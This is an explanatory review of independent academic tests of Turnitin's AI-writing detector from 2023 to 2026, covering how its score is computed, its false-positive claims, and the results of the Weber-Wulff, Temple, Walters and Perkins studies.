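# Independent academic tests of Turnitin's AI-writing detector, 2023 to 2026

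## What the detector reports and what an outside test must measure

Turnitin is an American education company whose main product checks student papers for plagiarism. When a student submits a paper through the university's course website, the software compares it with earlier papers and web pages, then gives the teacher a "Similarity Report" that marks the matching passages. More than 16,000 institutions license the service. On 4 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Turnitin added a second number to the report, an estimate of how much of the paper an AI wrote. Turnitin (2023) announced that over 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators would have the new detector from the first day.

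The detector reports an AI writing score, which is the percentage of a document's eligible prose that it labels as AI-written. Teachers and administrators see the score, but students see it only if a teacher shares the report. Turnitin tells teachers not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student.

Academics outside Turnitin cannot inspect how the detector works, so they test it by submitting texts whose authorship they know and comparing the scores with that authorship. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the score measures, which has changed several times since 2023.

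### How the score comes about

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more even and predictable than human prose. The detector is a neural network that Turnitin trained to recognize this difference from examples of both kinds of writing. According to Turnitin's launch FAQ (2023), the software split a paper into overlapping segments of five to ten sentences, scored the text between 0 (human) and 1 (AI), and averaged the results into one percentage.

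According to a white paper, Turnitin (2024), the detector slides a window of a few hundred words along the document one sentence at a time, and its network gives each window a score between 0 and 1. Each sentence falls in several windows, and its score is a weighted average of theirs. If that average passes a threshold, the detector counts the sentence as AI-written. The AI writing score is the percentage of sentences counted this way, and if it is above 20%, the whole document counts as AI-generated.

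A sentence's label depended partly on its neighbours. A human sentence beside a chatbot's paragraph shared windows with it and took on some of its score. A paper of only a few hundred words left little room for windows to overlap, and Turnitin warned at launch that results for such papers would be mostly "all or nothing". In October 2026 the company changed the design to better handle the points where human text changes to AI text. Turnitin says the model now scores each sentence directly, in the context of the surrounding text, and the document score is still the percentage of sentences over the threshold. Any test from before that month evaluated an older design.

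The detector scores only prose, meaning full sentences in paragraphs. It drops lists, headings, references, data tables, formulas and code before it computes the percentage. A 3,000-word lab report with 1,000 words of prose could thus show 50% if the detector flagged about 500 words. According to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, an August 2023 update added prose inside tables and fixed a bug that had sometimes highlighted bibliography entries.

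At launch, a paper needed at least 150 words of prose to receive a score. Turnitin raised the minimum to 300 in May 2023 because it had found the detector more accurate on longer text. For nine days that December, a bug allowed shorter papers to receive scores. The upper limit has been 30,000 words since July 2024.

To interpret a test of the detector, readers most need to know how Turnitin treats low scores. Seven weeks after launch, Turnitin (2023) reported more false positives among papers that scored below 20%, and began to mark those scores with an asterisk as less reliable. It had considered hiding them, but teachers wanted to see the number and judge for themselves. On 16 July 2024, the company hid them. A paper that scores between 1% and 19% now shows an asterisk with no number and no highlighted sentences, so a researcher cannot tell a 2% from a 19%. A score of zero still appears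 as zero.

The model behind the score has changed too. Turnitin trained the first version on text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the language models behind the original ChatGPT. A second version, released in December 2023, was also trained on paraphrased AI text (chatbot output reworded by another program), and from July 2024 reports showed this text in a separate colour. Turnitin added detection of humanized text in August 2025 and made further updates in October 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026 it merged the two colours into one, saying that the signals separating plain from reworded AI text had become harder to interpret. Turnitin did not rescore old reports after any of these updates. The same essay can therefore get different scores in different years, and a published result describes only the version tested.

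### Error measures and the company's own figures

A detector produces a false positive when it labels human-written text as AI-written, and a false negative when it labels AI-written text as human-written. A false positive can get a student in trouble for honest work. *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) describes the case of Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University who received a zero for a reading summary after a detector flagged it. Olmsted, who says the detector was Turnitin's, got the grade changed but was warned about any future flag.

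Three rates summarise these errors over a set of test documents:

- The false positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector labels as AI-written. If it flags 3 of 60 human papers, the rate is 5%.
- Recall is the share of documents of one kind that it assigns to that kind. If it catches 30 of 40 AI papers, its recall for AI text is 75%.
- Accuracy is the share of all documents that it classifies correctly, in this case 87 of 100.

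The first two examples come from Turnitin's white paper, where the company also explains why it does not use accuracy. If 99 of 100 papers are human-written, a program that labels every paper human is 99% accurate but detects no AI writing. This objection is fair, and it also applies to outside studies, many of which lead with an accuracy figure that depends on their mix of human and AI papers.

Everything in the rest of this subsection is a company figure: Turnitin chose the documents, ran the test and published the totals.

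Turnitin's best-known claim is a false positive rate under 1%. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, made the claim in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, which defines a false positive as "fully human-written text" identified as AI-generated. After launch, Turnitin found that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. It ran 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and, in May 2023, restated the claim as under 1% for documents with over 20% AI writing. This means that at most about one in 100 human papers will score above 20%, not that fewer than 1% of the papers scoring above 20% are human. A human paper that scores 15% does not count as an error.

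The white paper reports a similar check on 719,877 student papers from before 2019. The first model flagged 0.70% of them, and the second flagged 0.51%, or about 3,700 papers. In a smaller test on roughly 9,000 human-written texts from three research collections, the first model missed the company's own target, flagging 1.30% of texts by native English speakers and 1.35% of those by learners. The second model flagged just under 0.9% of each group. Turnitin says it now repeats the larger check, on more than 700,000 papers, before every release.

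In May 2023, Turnitin defined its sentence-level figure of about 4% as the share of highlighted sentences that were written by a human. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* repeats that definition. A false positive rate in the ordinary sense would be the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. In The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers* (2023), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler took the figure to mean that the software "incorrectly flags 4 percent of writing", which does not follow. When Turnitin counted over all the sentences in its pre-2019 papers, the first model flagged 0.42% of them and the second 0.33%. The mistakes behind the 4% figure cluster in mixed text (documents to which both a person and an AI contributed). Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were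 right next to AI writing and only 10% were nowhere near any, as one would expect from a detector that uses sliding windows.

Turnitin also says that it lets some AI text go undetected to avoid wrongly flagging honest students' work. At launch it expected to miss up to 15% of AI-written text, and it gave the example of a paper that shows 50% but could contain as much as 65%. These figures don't quite agree. If the detector missed 15% of the AI text, a paper that shows 50% would contain about 59%. For the paper to contain 65%, the detector would have to miss nearly a quarter of the AI text. The current FAQ keeps the example.

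The white paper reports that, on whole documents, the second model detected 91% of 2,970 papers written wholly or partly by AI. It also detected 78% of 1,768 papers of paraphrased AI text, compared with 52% for the first model. On 7,610 documents from GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model of 2023, the white paper puts the first model's recall at 39.7%, although Turnitin had called its preliminary GPT-4 results promising in the launch FAQ. The second model's recall on those documents was 76.8%. For most of 2023, the detector's performance therefore depended heavily on which chatbot a student had used, and a test using only GPT-3.5 text would not have shown this.

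### What a flag is worth

A teacher who sees a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be wrong. That depends partly on what share of the essays were AI-written, so the false positive rate alone is not enough to work it out.

This example uses 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by humans, and assumes the detector catches 85 of the AI-written ones. The rates below are illustrative, and the 4% column is a rate for whole documents, not Turnitin's figure for sentences.

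| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 85 | 85 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 36 |
| All flags | 94 | 121 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 1 in 10 | about 3 in 10 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 94.9% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in both columns, but the share of wrong accusations triples. A program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on the same documents.

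The share of essays written by AI matters just as much, because a flag is much weaker evidence in a class where few students use AI. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators*, a company release from early 2026, reports that 3.3% of English submissions scored 80% or more between April and August 2023, against 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. These figures come from different versions of the detector itself, so they are only a rough guide to how many papers were AI-written. If 33 of the thousand essays were AI-written instead of 100, with the same 1% false positive rate and the same recall, about one flag in four would be wrong. With 148, it would be about one in sixteen.

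Small error rates are also hard to measure. If the true false positive rate is 1%, a researcher who submits 50 human essays has about a 60% chance of seeing no false flags. Finding none in a study of that size is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a study would need about 300 human essays and no false flags. The researchers would also need to be sure that people really wrote the essays, which since late 2022 means using either papers written before then or writing done under supervision.

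### Who can run a test

Turnitin sells to institutions, so an academic who wants to test its detector generally needs access through an employer. Before launch, the company refused to give customers early access for trials, saying it was bringing the product to market "at an accelerated speed". Since January 2024, universities have had to license an additional product, Originality, to get the detector. Their administrators can also switch the detector off.

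Journalists have had mixed success testing the detector. Before its release, Fowler tried it on 16 samples, some written by students and some with ChatGPT's help, and it got more than half of them at least partly wrong. Sixteen samples are too few to estimate an error rate. When Davalos and Yin tested detectors for Bloomberg Businessweek in 2024, Turnitin declined to make its service available. They ran two rivals, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University had received before ChatGPT existed, and the tools wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of them. For Turnitin, they could report only the company's claim that its false positive rate for whole documents is below 1%.

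Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had the same problem a year earlier. He and his colleagues had concluded that no publicly available detector was reliable enough for practical use, but they had not tested Turnitin's. A company spokeswoman told The Washington Post that its technology was "minimally similar" to the tools in the study. That may well have been true, but outsiders had little way to check. Feizi asked Turnitin to publish its full accuracy results and to let independent researchers test the software on real student essays, with separate results for different groups of students. He also proposed that any detector used on students meet a far stricter standard, a false positive rate of 0.01%, which he thought was unattainable. By the arithmetic above, confirming such a rate would take some 30,000 human essays without a single false flag. Few university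 researchers have an archive of that size, though Turnitin does. The company did offer a login to one academic group, Weber-Wulff and colleagues, for a comparison of fourteen detectors in 2023.

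## The first large comparison: Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 2023

The researchers who accepted Turnitin's offer of a login belonged to a working group of the European Network for Academic Integrity. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) ran the same 54 documents through fourteen detectors. They ranked Turnitin first, but several of the other thirteen tools were very weak. They judged all fourteen by what a university would need before accusing a student, and concluded that the tools are "neither accurate nor reliable".

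### How the researchers built the test

Eight authors and one collaborator each prepared six documents in English, one for each of these sets:

- Human text: about 10,000 characters (roughly 1,600 words) at undergraduate level, in the writer's own field, such as civil engineering, economics or history.
- Translated text: about the same length, written in one of seven other languages, from Bosnian to Swedish. Google Translate or DeepL then turned it into English.
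- Unmodified AI text (two sets): at least 2,000 characters, or a little over 300 words, from ChatGPT.
- Hand-edited AI text: ChatGPT output in which the researcher swapped in synonyms or reordered parts of sentences. Some researchers rewrote heavily and others changed only a few words.
- Paraphrased AI text: ChatGPT output that Quillbot, a rewriting program, reworded on its default settings.

The human texts had never been online, or even attached to an email, so ChatGPT could not have learned from them. Some earlier comparisons took their human samples from public websites, and those samples may not have been written by people or may have been in a chatbot's training data. The human documents could be five times as long as the AI ones, which is a weakness of the design because Turnitin says its detector is more accurate on longer text. The human documents may therefore have been easier to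 classify.

The researchers found twelve free detectors through web searches and social media. Turnitin then approached them, and they included it because so many universities use its software. They didn't want only one paid product in the test, so they also asked PlagiarismCheck, a smaller company, which agreed. The researchers tested the free tools in March 2023, Turnitin between 14 and 20 April, and PlagiarismCheck in early May. They ran each of the 14 tools on 54 documents, for a total of 756 tests.

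The tools were not all tested on the same amount of text. Many free tools accepted only short texts, so the testers cut sentences from the end of a document until it fitted. Compilatio, a free detector from a French anti-plagiarism company, accepted at most 2,000 characters, about a fifth of a human-written document. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck received every document in full.

### From scores to accuracy

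Some detectors give a percentage and others a phrase such as "likely AI-generated". To compare them, the researchers placed every result on a five-step scale. "Positive" here means AI-written.

| How human the tool rated the text | Label if a human wrote it | Label if ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | True negative | False negative |
| 60–80% | Partially true negative | Partially false negative |
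| 40–60% | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20–40% | Partially false positive | Partially true positive |
| 0–20% | False positive | True positive |

There is no standard way to turn five labels into one accuracy figure, so the journal article uses four methods. The strict count includes only fully true results. The inclusive count adds partially true ones, and the half-point count gives them half credit. The graded count awards 16 points for a fully true result, 8, 4 and 2 for the labels in between, and 1 for a completely false result, so a tool that got every document completely wrong would still score 6%.

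| Count | Turnitin | Compilatio | GPT-2 Output Detector | GPTZero | Content at Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76% | 74% | 72% | 54% | 33% |
| Inclusive | 81% | 80% | 74% | 78% | 33% |
| Half-point | 79% | 77% | 73% | 66% | 33% |
| Graded | 81% | 79% | 75% | 68% | 43% |

Turnitin ranks first and Compilatio second on every count. GPTZero, one of the best-known free detectors, ranks eighth on three counts and third on the inclusive count. It ranks higher there because it often gave the hedged answer that a text "may include parts written by AI".

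Weber-Wulff and colleagues write in their discussion that all the tools scored below 80%. That is true on the strict count and on the average of the four counts, which is 79% for Turnitin, but Turnitin scored 81% on both the inclusive and graded counts. The preprint, posted in mid-2023, had the same sentence and already included Turnitin's 81% on the graded count. The journal version, published that December, added the inclusive count and a table of precision (the share of a tool's flags that are right), but Turnitin's results and the verdict stayed the same.

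### What the detectors got right and wrong

On the strict count, Turnitin classified 41 of the 54 documents correctly. The next table shows its results for each set, alongside those of the two most extreme tools and the average for all fourteen.

| Set of nine documents | Turnitin | GPTZero | Content at Scale | Average of all 14 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9 | 6 | 9 | 94% |
| Human, machine-translated | 9 | 3 | 9 | 69% |
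| ChatGPT, first set | 8 | 7 | 0 | 63% |
| ChatGPT, second set | 9 | 7 | 0 | 70% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 4 | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by machine | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15% |
| Total of 54 | 41 | 29 | 18 | 57% |

Turnitin's overall score of 76% combines two very different results. It classified 35 of 36 documents (97%) correctly in the first four sets, but 6 of 18 (33%) in the last two, which contained the edited and paraphrased texts. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. The same detector would have scored 97% if the researchers had left out the edited and paraphrased texts, and about 65% if those texts had made up half the test.

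Turnitin's only failure in the first four sets was a ChatGPT text that it rated as mostly but not overwhelmingly AI-written. If partially true results count as correct, Turnitin was the only tool that identified all 18 unmodified AI texts.

Turnitin produced no false positives on the 18 human and translated documents. It missed 10 of the 36 AI documents, four edited by hand and six paraphrased, which gives a recall of 72%. Weber-Wulff and colleagues define a miss as a false or partially false negative, but their table of labels shows only seven of those for Turnitin and lists the other three documents as "unclear".

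The study's scale also counts some results as misses that Turnitin's own rule would count as detections. The scale treats a percentage as a degree of confidence, but Turnitin's score is the share of the text flagged as AI-written, with a cutoff of 20%. A ChatGPT essay that scored 30% would be a miss in this study and a detection under Turnitin's rule. The published totals imply that only four of the 36 AI documents scored below 20%: one edited by hand and three paraphrased. A teacher would have seen a score of 20% or more on the other 32, including 14 of the 18 disguised ones. All the human documents scored below 20%, so the lower threshold would not have led to any false accusations in this test.

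The result on disguised text is therefore better than 6 out of 18 suggests, but still not good. A teacher who sees a score of 30% on an essay that ChatGPT wrote entirely, and takes it at face value, will conclude that the student wrote most of it.

GPTZero had the opposite problem. It missed only three of the 36 AI documents but flagged nine of the 18 human ones, six of them translated. The article mistakenly says that half of GPTZero's positive results would be false accusations. GPTZero flagged half of the human documents, but these made up only about one in five of the 42 documents it flagged in all. That share also depends on the mix of human and AI documents, and would be far higher in a class where most students wrote their own essays.

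Eight of the fourteen tools never labelled human text as AI-written, but that means little unless a tool also detects AI text. Content at Scale was one of the eight only because it never labelled anything as AI-written, and the paper calls it "completely useless". Turnitin had the highest recall of the eight, followed by Compilatio at 69%.

Turnitin led Compilatio by only one document on the strict count, and Compilatio did slightly better than Turnitin on the disguised texts, with 7 of 18. The GPT-2 Output Detector, a free demonstration built for a language model two generations older than the one behind ChatGPT, was two documents behind Turnitin. Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023) argued that the sample was too small to judge any single checker and better suited to comparing kinds of text. That seems right, because Turnitin's one-document lead could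 easily disappear with a different set of essays, while almost every tool did much worse on disguised AI text.

The tools also made more false accusations on translated texts, at a rate of 11.1% across all tools, compared with 2.4% on untranslated human texts. Weber-Wulff and colleagues worry about students who write in their first language and then translate their own work. Plagiarism Today questioned whether flagging such a paper is a false accusation, since some teachers forbid machine translation. Turnitin flagged none of the nine translated texts, which protects these students but doesn't help teachers enforce such a ban.

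### Why the authors rejected all fourteen tools

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that universities should not use any of the systems they tested, partly because of the error rates. Averaged over the fourteen tools, about 20% of unmodified AI texts would pass as human, compared with about half of texts edited by hand and an even higher share of paraphrased ones. The researchers expected light editing to be the most common form of cheating because a student can do it in minutes.

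Their other argument would apply even to a much better detector. A plagiarism checker also makes mistakes, but it shows the teacher the source that a passage matches, so the student can look at it and dispute the match. An AI detector gives a number or a phrase but no evidence that either of them can check. A student accused on that basis alone, the authors write, "would have no possibility for a defence". They accept that a score can give a teacher a hint to follow up by talking with the student, but they would rather universities redesign assessment than rely on detection.

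Trevisiol and Schmitt (2024) at the University of Konstanz took up this second argument in *How useful are AI text detection tools?*, after trying a German academic text on most of the free tools. They asked what an examiner could do with a detector's result even if the detector were always correct, since "it only provides an answer, but no evidence". Three of the tools, including OpenAI's, had already disappeared by then.

 

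Researchers disagreed more about accuracy. Weber-Wulff told MIT Technology Review that "these tools don't work" (*AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool*, 2023). Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who wasn't involved in the study, told the magazine that many detectors were inaccurate but not all were "a complete disaster". He gave Turnitin as an example, saying it had detected some AI text with a fairly low false positive rate. The study's results support Goldstein's view for unmodified text, but Weber-Wulff's for disguised text.

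### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin responded on its British website with Rowell's post *European study helps emphasise need to rethink AI writing and assessment*. Rowell quotes the "neither accurate nor reliable" verdict and adds that Turnitin's detector "scored higher than the others". The post gives no accuracy figure and does not mention the disguised texts that the detector missed. Most of it is about the need to rethink assessment, which the company and the researchers agree on.

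Turnitin's later documents leave out the study's verdict. Its 2024 white paper cites the study, along with two others, as evidence of "zero false accusations". This correctly reports one result, and the choice of that result is consistent with Turnitin's objection to accuracy as a measure. According to Sparks in *AI detection doesn't work*, an earlier white paper cited the study as showing that Turnitin "outperformed all other AI writing detection solutions on the market", although the researchers had tested only thirteen others.

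Sparks, who sells a rival approach to teaching writing, accused Turnitin of lying by omission. Eric Wang, then Turnitin's vice-president for AI, replied in an interview that doctors use cancer screening despite its false positives, and that no school should give a zero based on Turnitin's result alone. Sparks also misread the study, taking an accuracy of about 80% to mean a 20% chance of harming a teacher's relationship with a student through a baseless accusation. All of Turnitin's errors in the study were failures to recognize AI text, not false accusations.

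The researchers disclosed that two of them helped to organize a conference that Turnitin sponsored, and the journal version adds Compilatio as a sponsor. The two companies' tools finished first and second. The authors say the sponsorship had no influence, and they recommend that universities use neither product, which goes against the sponsors' interests.

### How far the results reach

All the AI text came from the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Turnitin had trained its first model on text from the same family of language models, so the test was close to a best case for Turnitin. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review that the study would have been more helpful if it had included other chatbots. By Turnitin's own figures, its first model had low recall on GPT-4 text, which supports Luccioni's point.

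The researchers did not test text that alternates between a student's own writing and a chatbot's, though they thought this kind of mixing was the most typical of students. The closest they came was the hand-edited set, in which a person only altered text that ChatGPT had written. The result for disguised text is not settled either, and Temple University's test of the same detector got a different one.

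Turnitin knew that the documents were part of a test, and the researchers list a demonstration site as its web address. Nothing suggests that the company treated the documents specially, but the researchers could not rule it out, and they caution that the two paid tools' results may differ from the free tools' for this reason. They did not systematically check whether a tool gives the same answer twice. When testers accidentally resubmitted one document to Check for AI five days later, its rating rose from low risk to high risk.

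Turnitin also soon changed the detector they had tested. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that by late May 2023 the company had changed how it scored opening and closing sentences, where it had found more false positives. Turnitin replaced the whole model in December, the month the study appeared in a journal. The new model caught far more paraphrased AI text in Turnitin's own test, so the study's weakest result for Turnitin comes from a detector that teachers no longer use.

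The most serious limit is the number of documents, above all for false positives. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human documents, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 18 documents:

| True false positive rate | Chance of no false flags in 18 documents |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 4% | 48% |
| 15% | 5% |

Turnitin produced no false positives on the study's 18 human-written documents, but a detector that wrongly flagged one such document in 25 would have about an even chance of the same result. With a false positive rate of about 15%, a detector would flag none of the 18 only 5% of the time, so the study can rule out only rates higher than that with 95% confidence. For the nine documents that people wrote directly in English, the limit rises to 28%.

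The result is therefore consistent with Turnitin's claim of a false positive rate under 1%, but it provides very little evidence for it. Supporting the claim would take the 300 or so human-written documents mentioned earlier, with none wrongly flagged, or about 470 with one wrongly flagged. The documents would also need to come from many different writers. In this study, nine people wrote all 18 human texts.

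## Further tests of human, AI-generated and disguised text, 2023 and 2024

The fourteen-tool comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues used only nine texts of each kind. Temple University in Philadelphia used 30 of each when it tested Turnitin's detector in 2023, and the detector did much better on disguised AI text than in the fourteen-tool comparison. Two other studies that year added text from GPT-4, which Weber-Wulff and colleagues had left out. Their detection rates range from about half to nearly all, partly because the studies defined a detection differently.

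### Temple University's 120 texts

Temple's teaching centre published its results in an institutional report, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Turnitin's AI Writing Indicator Model*. The testers submitted 120 texts in four equal groups: human text, unmodified AI text, AI text altered to hide its origin, and mixed text.

| Kind of text (30 of each) | Counted as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 28 | 93% |
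| Unmodified AI | 23 | 77% |
| Disguised AI | 19 | 63% |
| Mixed | 13 | 43% |
| All 120 | 83 | 69% |

Turnitin wrongly flagged at most two of the 30 human texts as AI-written. With so few texts, this result rules out only false-positive rates above about 20%, so it is little help in checking Turnitin's claim of a rate under 1%.

Temple's figures for AI text understate the detector's performance, because Temple counted an AI text as correct only if it scored exactly 100%. A ChatGPT essay that scored 95% would have counted as a failure. Temple also counted as failures five of the 60 unmodified and disguised AI texts that Turnitin could not rate, possibly because they had too little prose. The other 55 scored 43% or more. By Turnitin's own cutoff of 20%, the detector caught 55 of 60 (92%), or every text that it rated. With that cutoff, the total for the whole test would rise from 83 to 96 out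 of 120 (80%).

Both standards are defensible. The 20% rule measures whether a paper would have come to a teacher's attention, while Temple's standard measures whether the teacher would have learned how much of it was AI-written.

Temple's result for disguised text is hard to reconcile with the fourteen-tool study, in which Turnitin fully recognized only two of nine paraphrased texts. The pass mark can't explain the gap, since Temple's was stricter. Chance probably can't explain all of it either. A detector that succeeds 63% of the time would recognize two or fewer out of nine texts less than 2% of the time, although Temple's 63% is only an estimate. The disguises may have differed in strength, since rewording can change a few words or most of a sentence. Length may also have mattered, since the paraphrased texts in the earlier study could be little more than 300 words long. Turnitin was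 also adjusting the detector that spring. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

Turnitin performed worst on mixed text. Temple lists outcomes for only 27 of the 30 texts in this group, so the success rate is 43% if the missing three were failures and 48% if they are excluded. It is also unclear what score should count as a success for a mixed text. If an essay is half AI-written and Turnitin scores it at 30%, one researcher could call that a detection and another an error of 20 percentage points.

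Temple's more troubling finding was that the sentences Turnitin highlighted in mixed texts were unrelated to the ones the AI had written. The detector's overlapping windows could blur the highlights somewhat, but most should still fall on or near the AI passages, at least if those passages are longer than a few sentences. If the highlights fell at random in an essay that was half AI-written, about 50% of them would be wrong, compared with Turnitin's figure of about 4%. The highlights would not have helped a teacher decide which passages to ask a student about. Studies in 2025 and 2026 examined mixed text more closely.

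Temple then ran its human, AI and mixed texts through four other detectors: ZeroGPT, Copyleaks, Crossplag and Content at Scale. Temple University's *Addendum to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Turnitin's AI Writing Indicator Model* judges them "seemingly less reliable" than Turnitin and finds their written verdicts more confusing. One of the four did not rate any of the human texts as fully human, and some recognized none of the AI texts. The addendum gives no counts. Part of its evidence is that none of the four got every human text right, but Turnitin didn't either. The testers also ran the addendum itself, which people had written, through GPTZero, which reported a 48% probability that AI had written all of it. Temple recommended that teachers work on preventing dishonesty instead of relying on detectors to catch it.

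### Two results on GPT-4 text

The first outside results on GPT-4 text were a good deal better than Turnitin's own figure of 39.7%, but they disagreed with each other.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Designed to Detect AI-Generated Writing*, William Walters (2023) compared 16 detectors on 126 short papers of the kind that American universities assign in first-year writing courses. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and students each wrote 42. The AI papers were literature reviews on topics from the sciences and humanities, according to *Originality.ai Ranked Among Top-Tier AI Text Detectors According to the Study*, a page by the company behind one of the detectors. The student papers came from a set of 178 that a writing course at Manhattan College had collected in 2014 and 2015, so it is about as certain as possible that humans wrote them. They are also real coursework, whereas academics wrote the human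 texts for the fourteen-tool study.

Walters sorted every detector's answers into "AI", "human" and "uncertain". Turnitin, Copyleaks and Originality.ai had high accuracy on all three sets of papers. Most of the other 13 detectors distinguished GPT-3.5 papers from student papers reasonably well but had much more trouble with GPT-4 papers. Chaka (2024) reports in *Accuracy pecking order* that Turnitin and Copyleaks tied for first, ahead of Originality.ai. Originality.ai says on its own page that its detector correctly identified every AI paper and 95% of the student papers, and was uncertain about the other 5%. That is 124 correct answers out of 126. If Turnitin did better, it gave a wrong or uncertain answer for at most one paper.

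This is the best result for Turnitin in any of the studies so far. It probably applies to the first model, because the second came out only in December 2023. False positive rates across the 16 tools ranged from zero to 31%, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). The *Advisory* recommends that teachers there avoid AI detectors but acknowledges that Turnitin did better than most in this test. With only 42 student papers in the sample, Turnitin's true false positive rate could be as high as 7% if it flagged none of them, and as high as 11% if it flagged one. Walters also included no disguised text, so the AI papers were the easiest kind to catch.

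Copyleaks tied with Turnitin in this study, but Temple had found it less reliable, which is a reason not to read much into the order of the top tools.

Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023) conducted the study reported in *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* at a private university in Southeast Asia where teaching is in English and most students write it as a second language. They selected 25 take-home assignments from 70 business-school assessments and produced GPT-4 submissions for 22 of them. The other three required things a chatbot could not supply, such as primary research or a topic approved in advance. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write more like one of their students, partly to make detection harder, but it repeatedly returned to its usual style and invented references. They did not reword its output with another program, and their only manual edits were basic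 formatting.

Turnitin found some AI writing in 20 of the 22 submissions, which is the study's headline figure of 91%. The other headline figure is that Turnitin labelled only 54.8% of the content as AI-written, on average, although GPT-4 had written all of it. (The scores in the study's own table average about 52%.) The individual scores allow a comparison with Temple under three different pass marks:

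| What counts as a detection | Temple, 60 unmodified and disguised AI texts | Perkins and colleagues, 22 GPT-4 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| A score of exactly 100% | 42 (70%) | 2 (9%) |
| A score above 20% | 55 (92%) | 15 (68%) |
| Any score above zero | 55 (92%) | 20 (91%) |

Temple used the strictest of these standards to report its results, while Perkins and colleagues used the most lenient. Turnitin's headline detection rate was therefore higher for the GPT-4 submissions (91%) than in Temple's test (77%), even though it did much worse on them. The lenient standard can also produce more false positives, which the table does not show, because if any score above zero counts as a detection, any human paper that scores above zero has to count as a false positive. Five of the 20 "detected" submissions scored between 4% and 18%, and today a teacher would see only an asterisk on them.

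Perkins and colleagues contrast the 54.8% with Turnitin's statement that it misses at most 15% of AI text, and conclude that careful prompting is an effective way to evade detection. Their design doesn't establish that, because they had no comparison group of GPT-4 papers written from plain prompts and so could not separate the effect of the prompts from that of a new chatbot. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and the researchers finished their submissions by 7 April, three days after Turnitin's detector launched. They thought it likely that Turnitin had not yet tuned the detector for GPT-4. A company representative confirmed this at the end of May, two days after the researchers posted a preprint of the study, *Game of Tones* (2023).

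The type of assignment may have mattered too. Seven submissions scored below 20%, and five were reflections on work experience, personal plans or blog posts. For tasks about "lived experiences", the researchers had to give the chatbot extra details about the university, such as its student societies. Conventional essays and reports mostly scored far higher, as they did for Walters, but one personal reflection scored 100% and one business essay scored zero.

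In 2024, several of the same researchers tested seven detectors on text from GPT-4 and two other chatbots, this time comparing unmodified text with disguised versions. According to Mount Royal University, Turnitin's accuracy was 50% on the unmodified text and 7.9% after light changes, the largest drop of any tool in the study. The 7.9% figure is far below Temple's result for disguised text and closer to what the fourteen-tool study found. Turnitin did not flag any of the human texts, according to a table in The Decoder's *Study cautions against use of AI text detection tools in higher education*. Copyleaks detected more AI text than any other tool but also flagged half of the human texts. All the false positive rates in the table are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the researchers used very few human texts.

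### What markers did with the scores

Turnitin tells teachers to combine the score with their own judgement. The 2023 study by Perkins and colleagues is the only one of these tests that looked at what happens when they do. The researchers invented a student, enrolled them in the relevant modules and handed in the GPT-4 papers during the normal marking period. The 15 markers received these alongside 963 papers from real students and could see Turnitin's AI score for each paper. They knew that some of the papers were tests, because the ethics procedure required their consent. The researchers had asked them to report any paper they suspected through the usual misconduct process.

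They referred 12 of the 22 test papers (54.5%).

| Turnitin's score | Test papers | Referred by markers |
|---|---|---|
| 70–100% | 11 | 8 |
| 30–48% | 4 | 2 |
| 4–18% | 5 | 2 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 |

Markers were more likely to refer papers with high scores, and the pattern is stronger than the table suggests. Nine of the twelve referred papers had scores of 46% or more. The other three had scores of 30%, 18% and 13%, and in each case the marker recognized the paper as one of the researchers' own. One of these markers explained that the paper lacked personality and that each group in the class had been assigned a particular company to write about. All three papers came from small classes, with ten real submissions or fewer, where a teacher knows what each student is working on.

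However, a high score was often not enough to make markers act. They let through five papers with scores between 40% and 100%. One was an essay on brand management that Turnitin rated as entirely AI-written. Its marker gave it a mark of 70, slightly above the class average, and praised its "good clear thinking". Markers later told the researchers that this paper and two others, with Turnitin scores of 70% and 75%, had seemed genuine. In these cases the software was right, but the markers overrode it. Refusing to act on a score alone protects honest students from false positives, but it also lets some AI-written papers pass.

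The quality of the writing did little to help markers identify the GPT-4 papers. These papers averaged 52.3, compared with 54.4 for those by real students, and the ones that markers referred got about the same grades as the ones they missed. One paper that scored 80% for AI writing received a mark of 75, a first-class result in the British system.

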